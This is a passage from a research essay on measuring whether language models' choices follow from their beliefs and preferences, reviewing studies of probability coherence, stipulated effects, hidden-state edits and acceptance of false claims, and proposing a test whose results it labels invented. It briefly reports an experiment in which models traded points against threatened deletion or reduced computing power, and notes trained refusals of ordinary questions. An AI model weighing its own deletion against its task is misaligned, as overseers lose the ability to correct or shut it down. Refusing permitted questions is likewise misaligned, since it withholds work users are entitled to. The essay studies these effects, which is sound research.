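where N is the number of examples the model has in effect imagined, and β is the strength of the pull. With N = 8 and β = 1, the report is 0.8 times the underlying probability plus 0.1. Suppose a model believes that a patient has a 20% chance of one illness, a 30% chance of another, and no chance of having both. Its underlying probability for "one or the other" is 50%. It would report 26%, 34% and 50%, and the first two no longer add up to the third.

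These reports break the rules of probability but could still guide the model's choices. A higher belief always produces a higher report, so the reports lose no information about the beliefs. If the model diagnoses more often as its belief rises, the reports meet both of Yamin and colleagues' conditions, sufficiency and monotonicity. Conversely, a model could report coherent probabilities calculated from a textbook but make the diagnosis for every patient who has a cough, whatever those probabilities are. Both cases are possible because the rules of probability concern how reports fit with each other, whereas sufficiency and monotonicity concern how reports fit with choices.

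Yamin and colleagues found signs of this separation in their medical data. They compared each model's overall probability of illness with the average of its probabilities for different groups of patients, weighted by how likely the model thought each group was. For example, a model that thinks a patient is equally likely to exercise or not, and puts the risk of illness at 10% with exercise and 30% without, should give an overall risk of 20%. The models' figures were typically much less consistent than those of a statistical program trained on the true frequencies. Models that did well on the tests comparing reports with choices did not necessarily do well on this one.

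Beliefs can be coherent in both senses and still be false. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent. In their data, more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but the models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy.

### From diagnoses to the effects of actions

Most of this evidence concerns facts that do not depend on what the model chooses, such as whether a patient is ill. But support for speed cameras depends on their believed effect, which is the difference between the probability of an outcome with cameras and without them. Reports that are accurate enough for a single probability may be too noisy to measure this difference. If each report has an independent random error of about 5 percentage points, the difference has an error of about 7 points, which could easily be larger than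 a modest believed effect.

Systematic errors also matter when they change the difference between the two reported probabilities. Reporting both 5 percentage points too high leaves the difference unchanged, but a pull toward 50% shrinks it. Suppose a model assigns a value of 10 to fewer deaths and −2 to cameras, and believes that cameras raise the chance of fewer deaths from 20% to 42%. It should support cameras, since 0.22 × 10 − 2 = 0.2. With the pull from the earlier example, it would report 26% and 43.6%, a difference of 17.6 percentage points. The experimenter would calculate 0.176 × 10 − 2 = −0.24 and wrongly record a conflict between the model's support for cameras and its beliefs.

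Of the three domains in Smolin and Wilder's study, the social science questions are the closest to a means-ends test, because they concern what would happen under one treatment compared with another. The decisions included which condition to prioritize in a follow-up experiment. As in the other domains, the most capable models' answers fitted a single belief. For several weaker models, the reported probability lost more of the predictive information than it did in the other domains. The questions covered only the direction of an effect, so even the most capable models' results do not show that models can report its size.

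These beliefs need not be correct, and the models in *EconCausal* often expected effects that the published studies had not found. An earlier paper, *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), asked three models for fair betting odds on their answers to a causal judgment task. For two of them, the odds had no significant relationship with the models' accuracy or stated confidence. The third, GPT-4o, seemed to misunderstand the request and offered even odds 81% of the time when the question was short. Newer models might do better, but these results suggest that the number a model gives in answer to a causal question may not measure a belief.

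If the means is something the model would do itself, the experimenter also needs to know what the model believes about its own abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at various tasks. All of them were overconfident, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Overconfidence could matter for the quiz questions that Slama and colleagues used to test effort, because a model that is already sure of its answer has little reason to take more care, however strongly it prefers that the donation go through.

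The sufficiency test is also harder to run on policies. It requires knowing the truth about each case, which a patient's medical record can supply, but nobody can observe the same country in the same year both with and without new cameras. Researchers can still use the test where randomized experiments have measured a policy's average effect. Monotonicity is easier to check because it involves only reports and choices.

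But monotonicity can fail across different policies even if the model is coherent. Suppose a model believes that cameras would raise the chance of fewer deaths by 40 percentage points and that safer junctions would raise it by 30. If it assigns a value of 10 to fewer deaths, −5 to cameras themselves and 0 to safer junctions themselves, it should reject the cameras (0.4 × 10 − 5 = −1) and support the junctions (0.3 × 10 = 3). It prefers the policy it believes is less effective because the policies differ in more than their effectiveness. An experimenter can limit this problem by asking about cameras on many similar roads where the model expects different effects, or by changing what the model believes about cameras on a single road.

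## What happens when the experimenter sets the belief?

The simplest way to change what a model believes about cameras on a particular road is to tell it how well they would work there. The prompt might state that fatal crashes have a 70% chance of falling if the council installs a camera and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If the model accepts these *stipulated probabilities*, its believed effect is 0.6, and the experimenter doesn't have to rely on a noisy report. The prompt has to state both numbers, because a model given only the 70% could assume that crashes would probably fall without a camera.

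The experimenter can then vary the stated effect and the value of the end separately. Suppose a model values fewer fatal crashes at 10 points and fewer scraped bumpers at 2, and dislikes cameras by 2. The support formula gives these totals:

| | Stated effect of 0.1 | Stated effect of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| End: fewer fatal crashes | −1 | 4 |
| End: fewer scraped bumpers | −1.8 | −0.8 |

This model should support the camera only in the top right cell. A model that ignored the stated effect would give the same answer across each row, and a model that ignored the end would give the same answer down each column. The formula also predicts that the stated effect should matter more for the end the model values more, since raising the effect from 0.1 to 0.6 adds 5 points when the end is fewer fatal crashes but only 1 when it is fewer scraped bumpers. If the effect matters equally for both ends, the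 model may just approve of anything the prompt describes as effective.

### Rats, levers and free food

Psychologists developed this kind of test for animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food and know that pressing produces it, or it may press out of habit. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend their 1990 view that researchers should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on both. The action must change when the experimenter changes how much the animal wants the outcome (the desire criterion) and when the experimenter changes whether the action produces that outcome (the belief criterion).

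To test the desire, experimenters make the outcome less attractive. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the typical version. An animal learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it have its fill of one, say the pellets, and offers it the lever and chain again. An animal that acts on its desires should now favor the chain. Experimenters often give no rewards during this test, as in *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*. The animal then can't find out by pressing the lever that it leads to food it no longer wants. It has to combine what it remembers about the lever with how much it now wants pellets.

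To test the belief, the experimenter breaks the link between the action and the food. The rat first learns to press a lever for pellets, and then pellets also begin to arrive when it hasn't pressed. Animals respond by pressing less. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* defines the standard measure of the link as the probability of the outcome given the action minus its probability without the action. If a press brings a pellet 20% of the time and pellets come just as often without a press, the difference is zero. This measure has the same form as the believed effect, but it describes the real connection rather than the animal's belief about it.

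Free food could also reduce pressing by making the animal less hungry. The experiment in *Controlling one's world* guards against this by teaching marmosets two actions that produce different juices. Free juice makes an action pointless only if it is the kind that action produces, so the marmosets count as goal-directed only if they cut back on an action more when its own juice is free than when the other juice is. A test of a language model needs a similar control, such as a prompt with an equally prominent statistic that has no bearing on whether the camera works.

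If behavior doesn't change, the animal may lack the belief or the desire, or the experimenter may have changed something else. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who makes rats thirsty instead of hungry, expecting this to alter their desire for sugar solution. The switch to thirst affects what the rats do to get the solution only if they have already drunk it while thirsty. Without that experience, their unchanged behavior is little evidence of whether they act on desires. An experimenter who tells a model that cameras work and sees no change in its support could make the same mistake if the model didn't believe the statement.

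Heyes and Dickinson also describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal predicts food and pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then canceled the food on any trial in which the pigeon pecked. Pecking died out, the signal was again followed by food, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It seems to have responded to the signal as a sign of food, regardless of what pecking caused. This habit would look sensible in the wild, where approaching signs of food usually works. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that an experimenter can distinguish such a habit from behavior guided by its effects only where the usual relations between actions and outcomes don't hold. This is a reason to stipulate unusual effects to a language model too, because a model that supports seat belts may have weighed their effect on deaths or may be repeating approval from its training text.

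### Estimating costs from diagnoses

The most detailed evidence on what a supplied probability does to a language model comes from *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, in which Yamin and colleagues estimate the costs behind models' diagnoses. With p as the model's reported probability of illness, the expected costs are

diagnose: (1 − p) · c_FP  
rule out: p · c_FN  
defer: c_D

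where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm, c_FN the cost of a missed illness and c_D the cost of deferring. To allow for random errors, Yamin and colleagues assume that

P(action) = exp(−expected cost of the action) / Σ exp(−expected cost of each action)

so cheaper actions are more likely, and they search for the three costs that make the observed decisions most probable. Only the ratios between the costs mean anything, because doubling them all, together with the randomness of the choices, would predict the same decisions.

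A hypothetical model shows how the ratios are calculated. It rules out the illness when it reports a risk below 20%, defers between 20% and 60%, and diagnoses the illness above 60%. At 60%, it is indifferent between diagnosing and deferring, so deferring must be as bad as a 40% chance of a false alarm. If a false alarm has a loss of 1, deferring has a loss of 0.4. At 20%, the model is indifferent between ruling out the illness and deferring, so 0.2 × c_FN = 0.4, and the loss from a missed illness, c_FN, is 2.

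Yamin and colleagues collected decisions under several prompts. The ordinary prompt described the patient and asked for a decision. Another added the probability that the model had reported for that patient in a separate context, and a third added the true probability, which the researchers had calculated. If a model uses the added probability and changes nothing else, its thresholds should stay the same. The invented model, for example, should still defer for a patient whose probability is 40%.

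### What the supplied probability changed

The table shows how often each model's decisions matched the ones implied by the costs estimated for that prompt.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With its own reported probability | With the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
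| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

When the prompt gave a probability, a single set of costs fitted the decisions much better. Giving the true probability improved the fit in 15 of the 16 pairs of model and illness. The exception was GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, where the fit fell from 98.6% to 83.0%. Yamin and colleagues report that some models almost always deferred under the ordinary prompt, and a deferral cost close to zero easily fits such behavior. That may be why the diabetes figure started so high.

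Part of the improvement would occur even if the models reasoned no better. Under the ordinary prompt, the analysts have to use a probability from another context. A model's repeated reports on the same patient typically differed by about 10 percentage points, so some of the mismatches are noise. When the probability is in the prompt, the analysts and the model are more likely to use the same one.

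The models' implied costs changed substantially when the prompt included a probability, so the high percentages don't mean that the costs stayed the same. The models deferred less, so their implied cost of deferral rose relative to that of a false alarm. This happened even when the probability was the model's own estimate. If the model had already been acting on that estimate, repeating it should have made little difference.

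Yamin and colleagues then tested whether supplying the true probabilities affected the model's decisions only by changing its beliefs. Using benchmark costs and the patients' true conditions, they calculated how much harm the model's decisions did before and after it received those probabilities. They compared the actual reduction in harm with two predictions. One replaced the model's reported probabilities with the true ones and kept its original costs. The other also replaced the original costs with those implied by the new decisions.

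The prediction that changed only the beliefs had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual reduction, so supplying better beliefs tended to help slightly less in the cases where it should have helped most. The prediction that changed both beliefs and costs had a correlation of 0.75. This higher correlation is partly a result of the method, because the researchers estimated the new costs from the same decisions whose effects they were predicting. It shows that a combination of beliefs and costs can describe what the models did, but nobody could have made this prediction before seeing those decisions.

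The invented model shows how the first prediction can fail. Suppose it outputs a 15% risk for a patient whose true risk is 40%. If its thresholds stay the same, giving it the true risk in the prompt should change a wrong "rule out" into a deferral. But suppose that, once the prompt contains a number, the model stops deferring and diagnoses the illness only when the number exceeds 50%. It will still rule out the illness, and the predicted benefit won't appear.

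Stating the costs also interfered somewhat with the models' reported beliefs. When Yamin and colleagues told models which costs to use, the implied costs usually moved toward the requested ones, though a minority moved away. A prediction that used the newly implied costs and kept the beliefs unchanged correlated at 0.91 with the actual effect. But the reported probabilities moved when the question about probability also mentioned the costs. For Llama, they typically differed from the standard reports by 22 percentage points, compared with 10 when the standard question was repeated. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the figures were 11 and 9. An experimenter who raises the value of an end therefore can't assume that the model's beliefs stay the same.

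### Why a number may change more than the belief

Yamin and colleagues conclude that supplying a probability also changes the effective preferences behind the models' choices. In their analysis, "preferences" covers everything about the decisions that the probabilities don't explain, and some of that may have little to do with how bad a model considers an error.

One possible explanation is the wording of the question, which asked the model whether it could decide if the patient was *likely* to have the illness. Without a number, a cautious model can reasonably answer that it can't. Once the prompt puts the risk at 70%, the patient is clearly likely to have it. The model would defer less because the question had become easier, and its threshold would move toward 50% because that is roughly where "likely" begins.

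The prompts in the paper's appendix also differ in the sample answer they show the model. The sample reads "Can decide: No" in the ordinary prompt and "Can decide: Yes" in the prompts that include a probability. Models often imitate examples, so this difference alone could have made them defer less when given a probability. Repeating the comparison with the same sample answer throughout would test this.

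A third explanation is that the model may have little confidence in its own estimate. People in Ellsberg's problem prefer bets with known chances, and a model could similarly defer because it doubts its 70%. If the prompt then presents 70% as an established estimate, the model may diagnose instead. Its probability and its aversion to errors are unchanged, but the analysis doesn't account for doubts about the estimate, so it wrongly implies that the model has become more averse to deferring.

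In a means-ends test, therefore, a model that changes its answer when the prompt states an effect may not have changed its causal belief. Suppose a model rejects cameras when the prompt contains no number, but supports them when it states an effect of 0.6. The model may have doubted that cameras work, or it may have believed in an effect of 0.6 all along and had some other reservation, worth −7 points, that the number reduced. If the model values the end at 10 and the number reduced the reservation to −2, the total would rise from 0.6 × 10 − 7 = −1 to 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4.

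A probability stated in the prompt might affect a model's choice in some way other than correcting its belief. The experimenter can test for this by supplying the model's own estimate, as Yamin and colleagues did, and checking whether its support changes. The experimenter can also put a probability in every prompt and compare 70% with 20%, instead of with no number, so that any effect of merely mentioning a number should be about the same in both conditions. The results for GPT-5 with high reasoning are encouraging because, across prompts that all contained a probability, nearly all its decisions fitted one set of costs for each illness. But in each of those conditions a patient had only one number, which usually agreed with the medical record. To learn whether the number affects the choice, the experimenter has to try several different numbers for the same patient or the same road.

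The supplied probability is also only the chance that a patient is ill, so the study is weaker evidence about prompts that specify how well an action works.

### A shortcut that stops being useful

An experimenter can also change what an action achieves and let the model find out. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models simulated office and computing jobs, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut. In two versions of every job, the instructions permitted the shortcut, but it helped complete the job in only one. Making the shortcut unhelpful resembles breaking the link between the lever and the food.

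The models used the shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless, a difference of about 16 runs with 210 runs per version. Both versions allowed the shortcut, so permission can't explain the difference. The result suggests that models sometimes take an action because of what it achieves. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded what the models did in the simulated environment, not what they believed about the shortcut. Some models may have used the useless shortcut because they thought it would help, or ignored the useful one because they didn't notice that it would.

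### Changing a belief inside the model

Text in a prompt can affect a model in many ways at once. Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to change a belief more directly. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. If some hidden states encode a belief, strengthening them should change the model's answer to the same prompt.

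Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tried this with Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They asked questions with two competing answers. For example, a prompt might falsely state that George Auriol worked in London and then ask where he worked, although the model knows it was Paris. To find out which answer a hidden state carries, they copied it into a separate run in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x" and looked at what the model wrote. If the text mentioned London, they counted London as present in that hidden state.

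They then picked a hidden state that carried the answer the model had not chosen, and added it to the model's processing at regular intervals during its reasoning, stopping just before the final answer. The model's scores for the two answers moved the intended way in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the direction of the change, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

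That standard is lenient. If a model's score for Paris exceeds its score for London by 5 points before the intervention and by 4 afterwards, the case counts as a success, even though the model still answers "Paris". The definition of belief is also broad. A hidden state from which one can read "London" may only make the model more likely to produce that word, as hearing the word might for a person who knows the answer is Paris. The tasks covered only facts and the meaning of pronouns, so the answers did not depend on which outcomes the model preferred.

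In a means-ends test, the experimenter would have to strengthen a belief such as "cameras reduce deaths", which relates two things and is probably harder to isolate than the name of a city. The edit could also make the model like cameras more without changing what it expects them to do. The experimenter could check for this by asking about an end that cameras can't affect, such as cleaner drinking water. If the edit also raises support for cameras as a means to that end, it has probably changed more than the belief about deaths.

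Okcu and colleagues changed both the written reasoning and the hidden states of gpt-oss-20b in their grid world. In one experiment, they combined the prompt for one decision with the opening of the reasoning from another, then forced the model to choose a move. On average, it gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning and 13% to 17% to the move that matched the prompt. In another experiment, they inserted a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model always switched to that move when it had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and it switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

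Edits to the hidden states had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues chose a stretch of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, where a decoder could estimate quite well how settled the model's decision was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random pattern of the same size. Replacing the hidden states of the whole stretch with those from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases.

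These results don't show that text is a better way to set a belief. The inserted sentence named a move, so the model could follow it without changing its mind about where the walls were. Borrowed reasoning mixes claims about the grid with a growing commitment to a move. Okcu and colleagues also found that the model's preferred move changed 682 times as it reasoned without interference, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its six reports about the grid becoming right or wrong. Moves can evidently change without much change in reported belief. A sharper test would be to insert a false claim about a wall, ask the model in a copy of the conversation where the wall is, and see whether its move changes to fit.

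The weak effect of the hidden-state edits is limited evidence too. Okcu and colleagues point out that it applies only to the layers and edits they tried. It also can't be compared directly with the success rates from the Paris and London experiment, because that experiment counted any movement in the right direction, while the hidden-state test required the model to choose the intended move.

### When the model doesn't believe the prompt

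A stipulation sets the belief only if the model accepts it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues provide some evidence on how far models accept false statements. They calculated how strongly each answer appeared in the hidden states, then subtracted the suggested answer's score from the score of the answer the model already knew, so a positive number means the known answer was stronger.

| Prompt | Gemma | Llama |
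|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False answer mentioned in an unrelated sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False answer asserted | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| False answer attributed to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False answer attributed to a reliable source such as an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| False answer asserted, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

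A plain assertion alone made the false answer dominant in Gemma, while in Llama the known answer stayed ahead even when the prompt included an instruction to defer to the user. The same stipulation can therefore set the belief in one model and only weaken the existing belief in another. The source of the claim made a difference in both models, so an experimenter might attribute the figures for cameras to a trial on similar roads. However, the statements in this study contradicted simple facts, and a model may more readily accept a claim about something uncertain. The studies in the Cochrane review differ widely in how much cameras reduced crashes, so an experimenter could plausibly stipulate either a large or a small effect.

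A model that only partly accepts the stated belief can look incoherent. Suppose a model thinks that cameras have an effect of 0.1, the prompt states 0.6, and the model ends up halfway, at 0.35. If it values the end at 10 and dislikes cameras by 4, its total is 0.35 × 10 − 4 = −0.5, and it should reject them. The experimenter, who assumes an effect of 0.6, calculates 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2 and records the rejection as a conflict.

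Testing several stated effects doesn't solve this. A model that values the end at 10 but moves its belief only halfway toward the stated effect will respond to a change in that effect exactly as much as a model that fully accepts it and values the end at 5. This is the same identification problem as before, except that the unknown is how far the model accepts the stated effect rather than what it believes.

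### Checking that the model accepted the number

Experiments on people often check that participants know what each action produces. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, participants tilted a vending machine left or right to get different products. They had to answer six questions in a row correctly about which tilt produced which product before the experimenters told them that one product was now worth fewer credits. They then made their choices without seeing the results. A participant who kept choosing the less valuable product had at least shown that they knew how to get the other one.

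With a language model, the experimenter can copy the conversation that contains the stipulation and ask there what would happen with and without the camera. Asking for the probability is a weak check, because the model can copy it from the prompt. A question that requires the model to use the number is harder to answer correctly by copying. For instance, the experimenter could ask on how many roads fatal crashes will fall if the council puts cameras on 50 roads like this one. A model that accepts the 70% should say about 35. If it says 25, it seems to be using 50%, and the experimenter can put that figure in the formula instead of 70%.

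A model can also do this arithmetic without believing the premise, much as a student can solve a problem about a frictionless plane. To check for this, the experimenter can add a question that invites disagreement, such as how likely the model thinks the stated figures are to be accurate. Asking the model to describe how it decided is less useful. When Yamin and colleagues asked models what the costs of diagnostic errors should be, the decisions implied by the answers matched the models' actual decisions only 24% to 58% of the time.

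Even a model that really accepts the stated effect may not use it when choosing. The paper on obsessive-compulsive disorder reports, as its title indicates, that people's actions diverged from their knowledge of what those actions produced. A language model could likewise use the stated effect when asked how effective cameras are, but not when a user wants advice. Another paper, *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, separates three sources of failure in people: they may not know what an action causes, may not value the outcome, or may not combine the two. A successful acceptance check makes the first explanation less likely, but the experimenter still has to establish that the model values the end before concluding that it failed to combine the two.

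Discarding the cases in which a model fails the check can bias the results. If the model more readily accepts favorable claims about policies it already likes, the remaining cases will contain too many of those policies, and its support will seem to follow the stated effect more closely than it does. The experimenter can avoid this by also reporting the results for all cases, using the model's answers to the check as the measure of belief.

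### Causes that nobody has heard of

Disbelief should be less of a problem if the model has no prior opinion about the means. The experimenter can invent a road coating, give it a meaningless name, and state how often the number of fatal crashes decreases on roads with and without it. The model can't have read that the coating is a waste of money or that it is popular with the police. The end should still be real, because the test depends on a preference the model already has, and a model may have no stable preference about the prosperity of an imaginary planet.

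Using an invented coating doesn't remove all of a model's earlier beliefs. Models tended to expect effects in *EconCausal*, and they may similarly assume that any coating in a question about road safety must do some good. Names can also carry associations. To cancel these out, the experimenter can describe two coatings and swap their figures in half of the prompts. If the model always supports the more effective coating, even when the other has the nicer name, its choice follows the figures.

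An invented cause can also reverse a familiar relation, as the experimenters did with the pigeon. The prompt might describe a coating that improves grip but leads drivers to speed up so much that fatal crashes increase. A model that acts on the stated effect should reject the coating, but one that merely associates better grip with safety would still support it.

Because the coating is unfamiliar, a model may treat it as a puzzle and calculate the right answer without the objections it would raise to a real policy, so its choices could be more orderly than usual. Those choices also wouldn't show why the model rejected speed cameras. If it supports the coating at a stated effect of 0.6 but rejects cameras at the same stated effect, it may doubt the figure for cameras or object to surveillance.

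## How can one test measure preference, causal belief and support together?

A model might reject speed cameras because it doubts they work or because it objects to them. To find out which, an experimenter has to measure both the doubt and the objection for the same roads the model makes choices about. The test proposed below combines methods from the studies above. It is not a published protocol, and its results are invented.

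The experimenter writes descriptions of 40 roads that differ in traffic, speed and crash history. One is a three-kilometer stretch of two-lane road that had six fatal or serious crashes in the last three years. The end is to have no more than four such crashes there in the next three years. Without an exact number, a model could take "fewer crashes" to mean one fewer in one question and half as many in the next.

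### The wording of the questions

| What the question measures | Wording, after the description of the road |
|---|---|
| Preference for the end | Which outcome would you prefer? A: The road has no more than four fatal or serious crashes in the next three years. B: It has five or more, and the council saves $500,000. |
| Probability with the camera | Suppose the council installs a speed camera on this road next month and changes nothing else. How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that the road will have no more than four fatal or serious crashes in the next three years? |
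| Probability with the alternative | The same question, beginning "Suppose the council leaves this road as it is". |
| Support | The council will either install a speed camera on this road or leave the road as it is. Which do you support? |
| Support at a stipulated effect | The support question, after this statement: "In a trial on similar roads, 70% of the roads with new cameras and 30% of the roads without them had no more than four such crashes. Assume that these figures apply here." |

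The preference question doesn't mention cameras. The experimenter varies the council's savings to find the sum at which the model switches from A to B. If the model is indifferent between them at $500,000, the end is worth $500,000 to it. The experimenter can then measure the model's objections to cameras on the same dollar scale. If the model doesn't care about the council's budget, or prefers fewer crashes to any sum, the experimenter needs a different unit, such as minor injuries.

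The belief questions are about what happens if the council installs a camera, because the model might treat a camera already on the road as a sign of danger. The probabilities of improvement with and without the new camera may both be high, since a road with an unusually bad record would probably improve anyway, so only the difference between them measures how much the model expects the camera to help.

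The camera questions should ask for the model's own estimate and its own choice, not for what experts or voters think, because a question about other people may not measure the model's own preference. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares the principles that models state with the choices they make in specific situations. In one example, the general question is whether people put physical attractiveness ahead of financial success when choosing a partner. The specific question tells the model that it is Peter and asks which of two women he likes. A "yes" to the general question is a belief about people, so a different answer to the specific question need not be a change of preference.

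Gu and colleagues also wrote ten paraphrases of each general question, and they recommend a new session for every prompt. In the camera test, the experimenter can likewise ask every question 20 times in separate contexts, using each of ten phrasings twice and reversing the order of the options the second time. The model reasons afresh before each answer, so that one unusual piece of reasoning doesn't determine the result. The stipulated version also needs a weak form, with 35% instead of 70%, so that the experimenter can compare two prompts that both contain numbers. For 40 roads, the two belief questions and three support questions require 4,000 answers.

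The choice questions should also allow "no preference". *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on choices between saving people of different nationalities. When the researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Without that option, an experimenter could mistake indifference for a weak or unstable preference.

### Other reasons to reject a camera

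A model may expect the camera to work and still have good reason to reject it. The experimenter can measure the combined strength of its objections by asking it to suppose that the number of crashes will be the same either way, and then asking whether it would prefer the camera, or no camera and an extra $100,000 in costs for the council. If it is indifferent, it values the camera itself at −$100,000. Further questions help to identify the reason.

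| Possible reason for rejection | Question that detects it | Result that suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The support question, with the fines refunded or the photographs deleted at once | Support rises |
| Moral objection to cameras | A choice between camera and no camera, with crashes, fines, privacy and cost all equal | The model still prefers no camera |
| A better alternative | The support question, adding that the council can't spend the money on anything else | Support rises |
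| Near-indifference to the end | The preference question, with smaller and smaller savings | A trivial sum is enough to make the model accept more crashes |
| Trained refusal | The support question about two brands of road paint | The model chooses a paint but won't take a side on cameras |
| Failure to combine belief and preference | The support question, with a rule that says how large an effect justifies a camera | The model follows the rule but rejects the camera without it |

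Testing a side effect at several sizes is better than comparing a harmful camera with a harmless one. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had models choose a number from 1 to 3 and receive that many points. In most versions, choosing 3 also had an unwelcome consequence for the model, such as deletion or less computing power, at one of 11 intensities. They asked 50 times at each intensity. The lowest intensity was zero, meaning no consequence, which helps to show whether a model is reacting to a word like "deletion" rather than to the threat. A camera test could range from a camera that stores nothing to one that keeps every driver's photograph for ten years. If the model objects just as strongly to the camera that stores nothing, privacy isn't the reason for its objection.

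Mikaelson and colleagues found no detectable trade-off in 26 of 48 combinations of model and consequence. But they told the model that its goal was to maximize its points, so a model that always chose 3 may have been following that instruction. The support question about cameras should therefore not give the model a goal.

A moral objection may also differ from a side effect in whether a larger benefit can outweigh it. If the model rejects the camera when it would prevent two deaths but accepts it when it would prevent 20, a large enough benefit can outweigh its objection. If it refuses however many lives the camera would save, it treats the objection as a constraint, much as the college reformer refuses to kill the old don. Either attitude can be coherent.

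Trained refusal can distort the results even when most answers are usable. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) put the questions from four political psychology experiments to ten models. They left a model out of an analysis if more than 10% of its expected answers were missing in any condition. This removed Claude Haiku 4.5 from the main comparison of opinions in all four studies and Gemini 2.5 Flash from three. Counting refusals as rejections will overstate the means-ends gap, while discarding them may leave only the least controversial means. It is safer to report refusals separately.

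A model can also refuse by making a cautious choice. One that has learned not to recommend government action might choose "leave the road as it is" without considering cameras. The experimenter can detect this by describing a road that already has a camera and asking whether the council should keep or remove it. A model that favors the existing situation will choose to keep the camera, while one that objects to cameras should choose to remove it.

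The last row of the table adapts the threshold question that Smolin and Wilder asked about kidney disease. For a model that values the end at $500,000 and the camera itself at −$100,000, the threshold is a 20-percentage-point increase in the chance of success. The experimenter can tell the model to support any camera that meets this threshold. If the model follows this rule, it can evidently use its belief about the camera's effect. If it rejects the same cameras when it has to weigh the benefit for itself, it may be failing to combine its beliefs with its preferences.

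### Predicting support

With everything in dollars, the support formula predicts each choice from the margin M:

M = E × V + c

E is the believed effect, V the value of the end, and c the value of the camera itself, which is negative if the model objects to it. To allow for some randomness in the answers, the experimenter fits

log[ P(support) / P(reject) ] = α + β × M

where β measures how strongly support depends on the margin, and α is any general tendency to say yes or no. The experimenter estimates α and β on half of the roads and predicts the model's support on the other half. Both numbers have to be the same for every road, or the formula could fit any answer.

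Three roads show how this works, with V at $500,000, c at −$100,000, α at zero and β at 0.02 per thousand dollars.

| Road | Believed effect | Margin | Predicted support | Observed support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | $100,000 | 88% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.10 | −$50,000 | 27% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.45 | $125,000 | 92% | 15% |

The model's support on the first two roads fits the predictions. On the third, the model expects the camera to work even better than on the first, but nearly always rejects it. Before calling this incoherent, the experimenter should check how this road differs from the others. Suppose its description mentions that it runs past a political party's headquarters. The model may reject the camera because it expects the police to use it to see who visits. If a new measurement of c for this road gives −$300,000, the margin is −$75,000 and the predicted support is 18%, which explains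 the rejections. If c is still −$100,000, they remain unexplained.

The stipulated version checks the belief measurement. Raising the stated effect from 0.05 to 0.40 should raise the margin by 0.35 × $500,000 = $175,000. If support rises about as much as this predicts but is only weakly related to the beliefs the model reported, the reports are probably a poor measure of what it believes. If support follows neither the stated effect nor the reported beliefs, the model may not be using its beliefs about cameras at all. Stating a probability can change things other than the belief, so this check can only supplement the ordinary version.

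### How much inconsistency noise creates

Errors in measuring beliefs make a coherent model look inconsistent. Suppose a model has no objections to any of 100 means, believes that 70 of them work, and supports exactly those 70. If the experimenter wrongly records 10% of its beliefs about the 70 means it supports and 10% of its beliefs about the other 30, seven means will appear under "doubted but supported" and three under "believed effective but rejected". The model will therefore appear inconsistent in 10% of cases.

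If a share t of the choices really conflict with the model's beliefs, and the experimenter misclassifies a share m of the beliefs regardless of whether there is a conflict, then

observed conflicts = t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × m

Model A's choices conflicted with its beliefs in 16% of cases, but if m were 10%, they would appear to conflict in about 23%. The experimenter can also calculate the true rate from the observed rate. If the observed rate is 26% and m is 10%, the true rate is (0.26 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20) = 20%.

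The experimenter can estimate m by asking for each belief twice. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other, the two will disagree in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. Taking the majority of five answers reduces the error rate from 10% to about 1%. Repetition can't remove an error that affects every answer in the same direction, such as one caused by a misleading word, so the phrasing has to vary.

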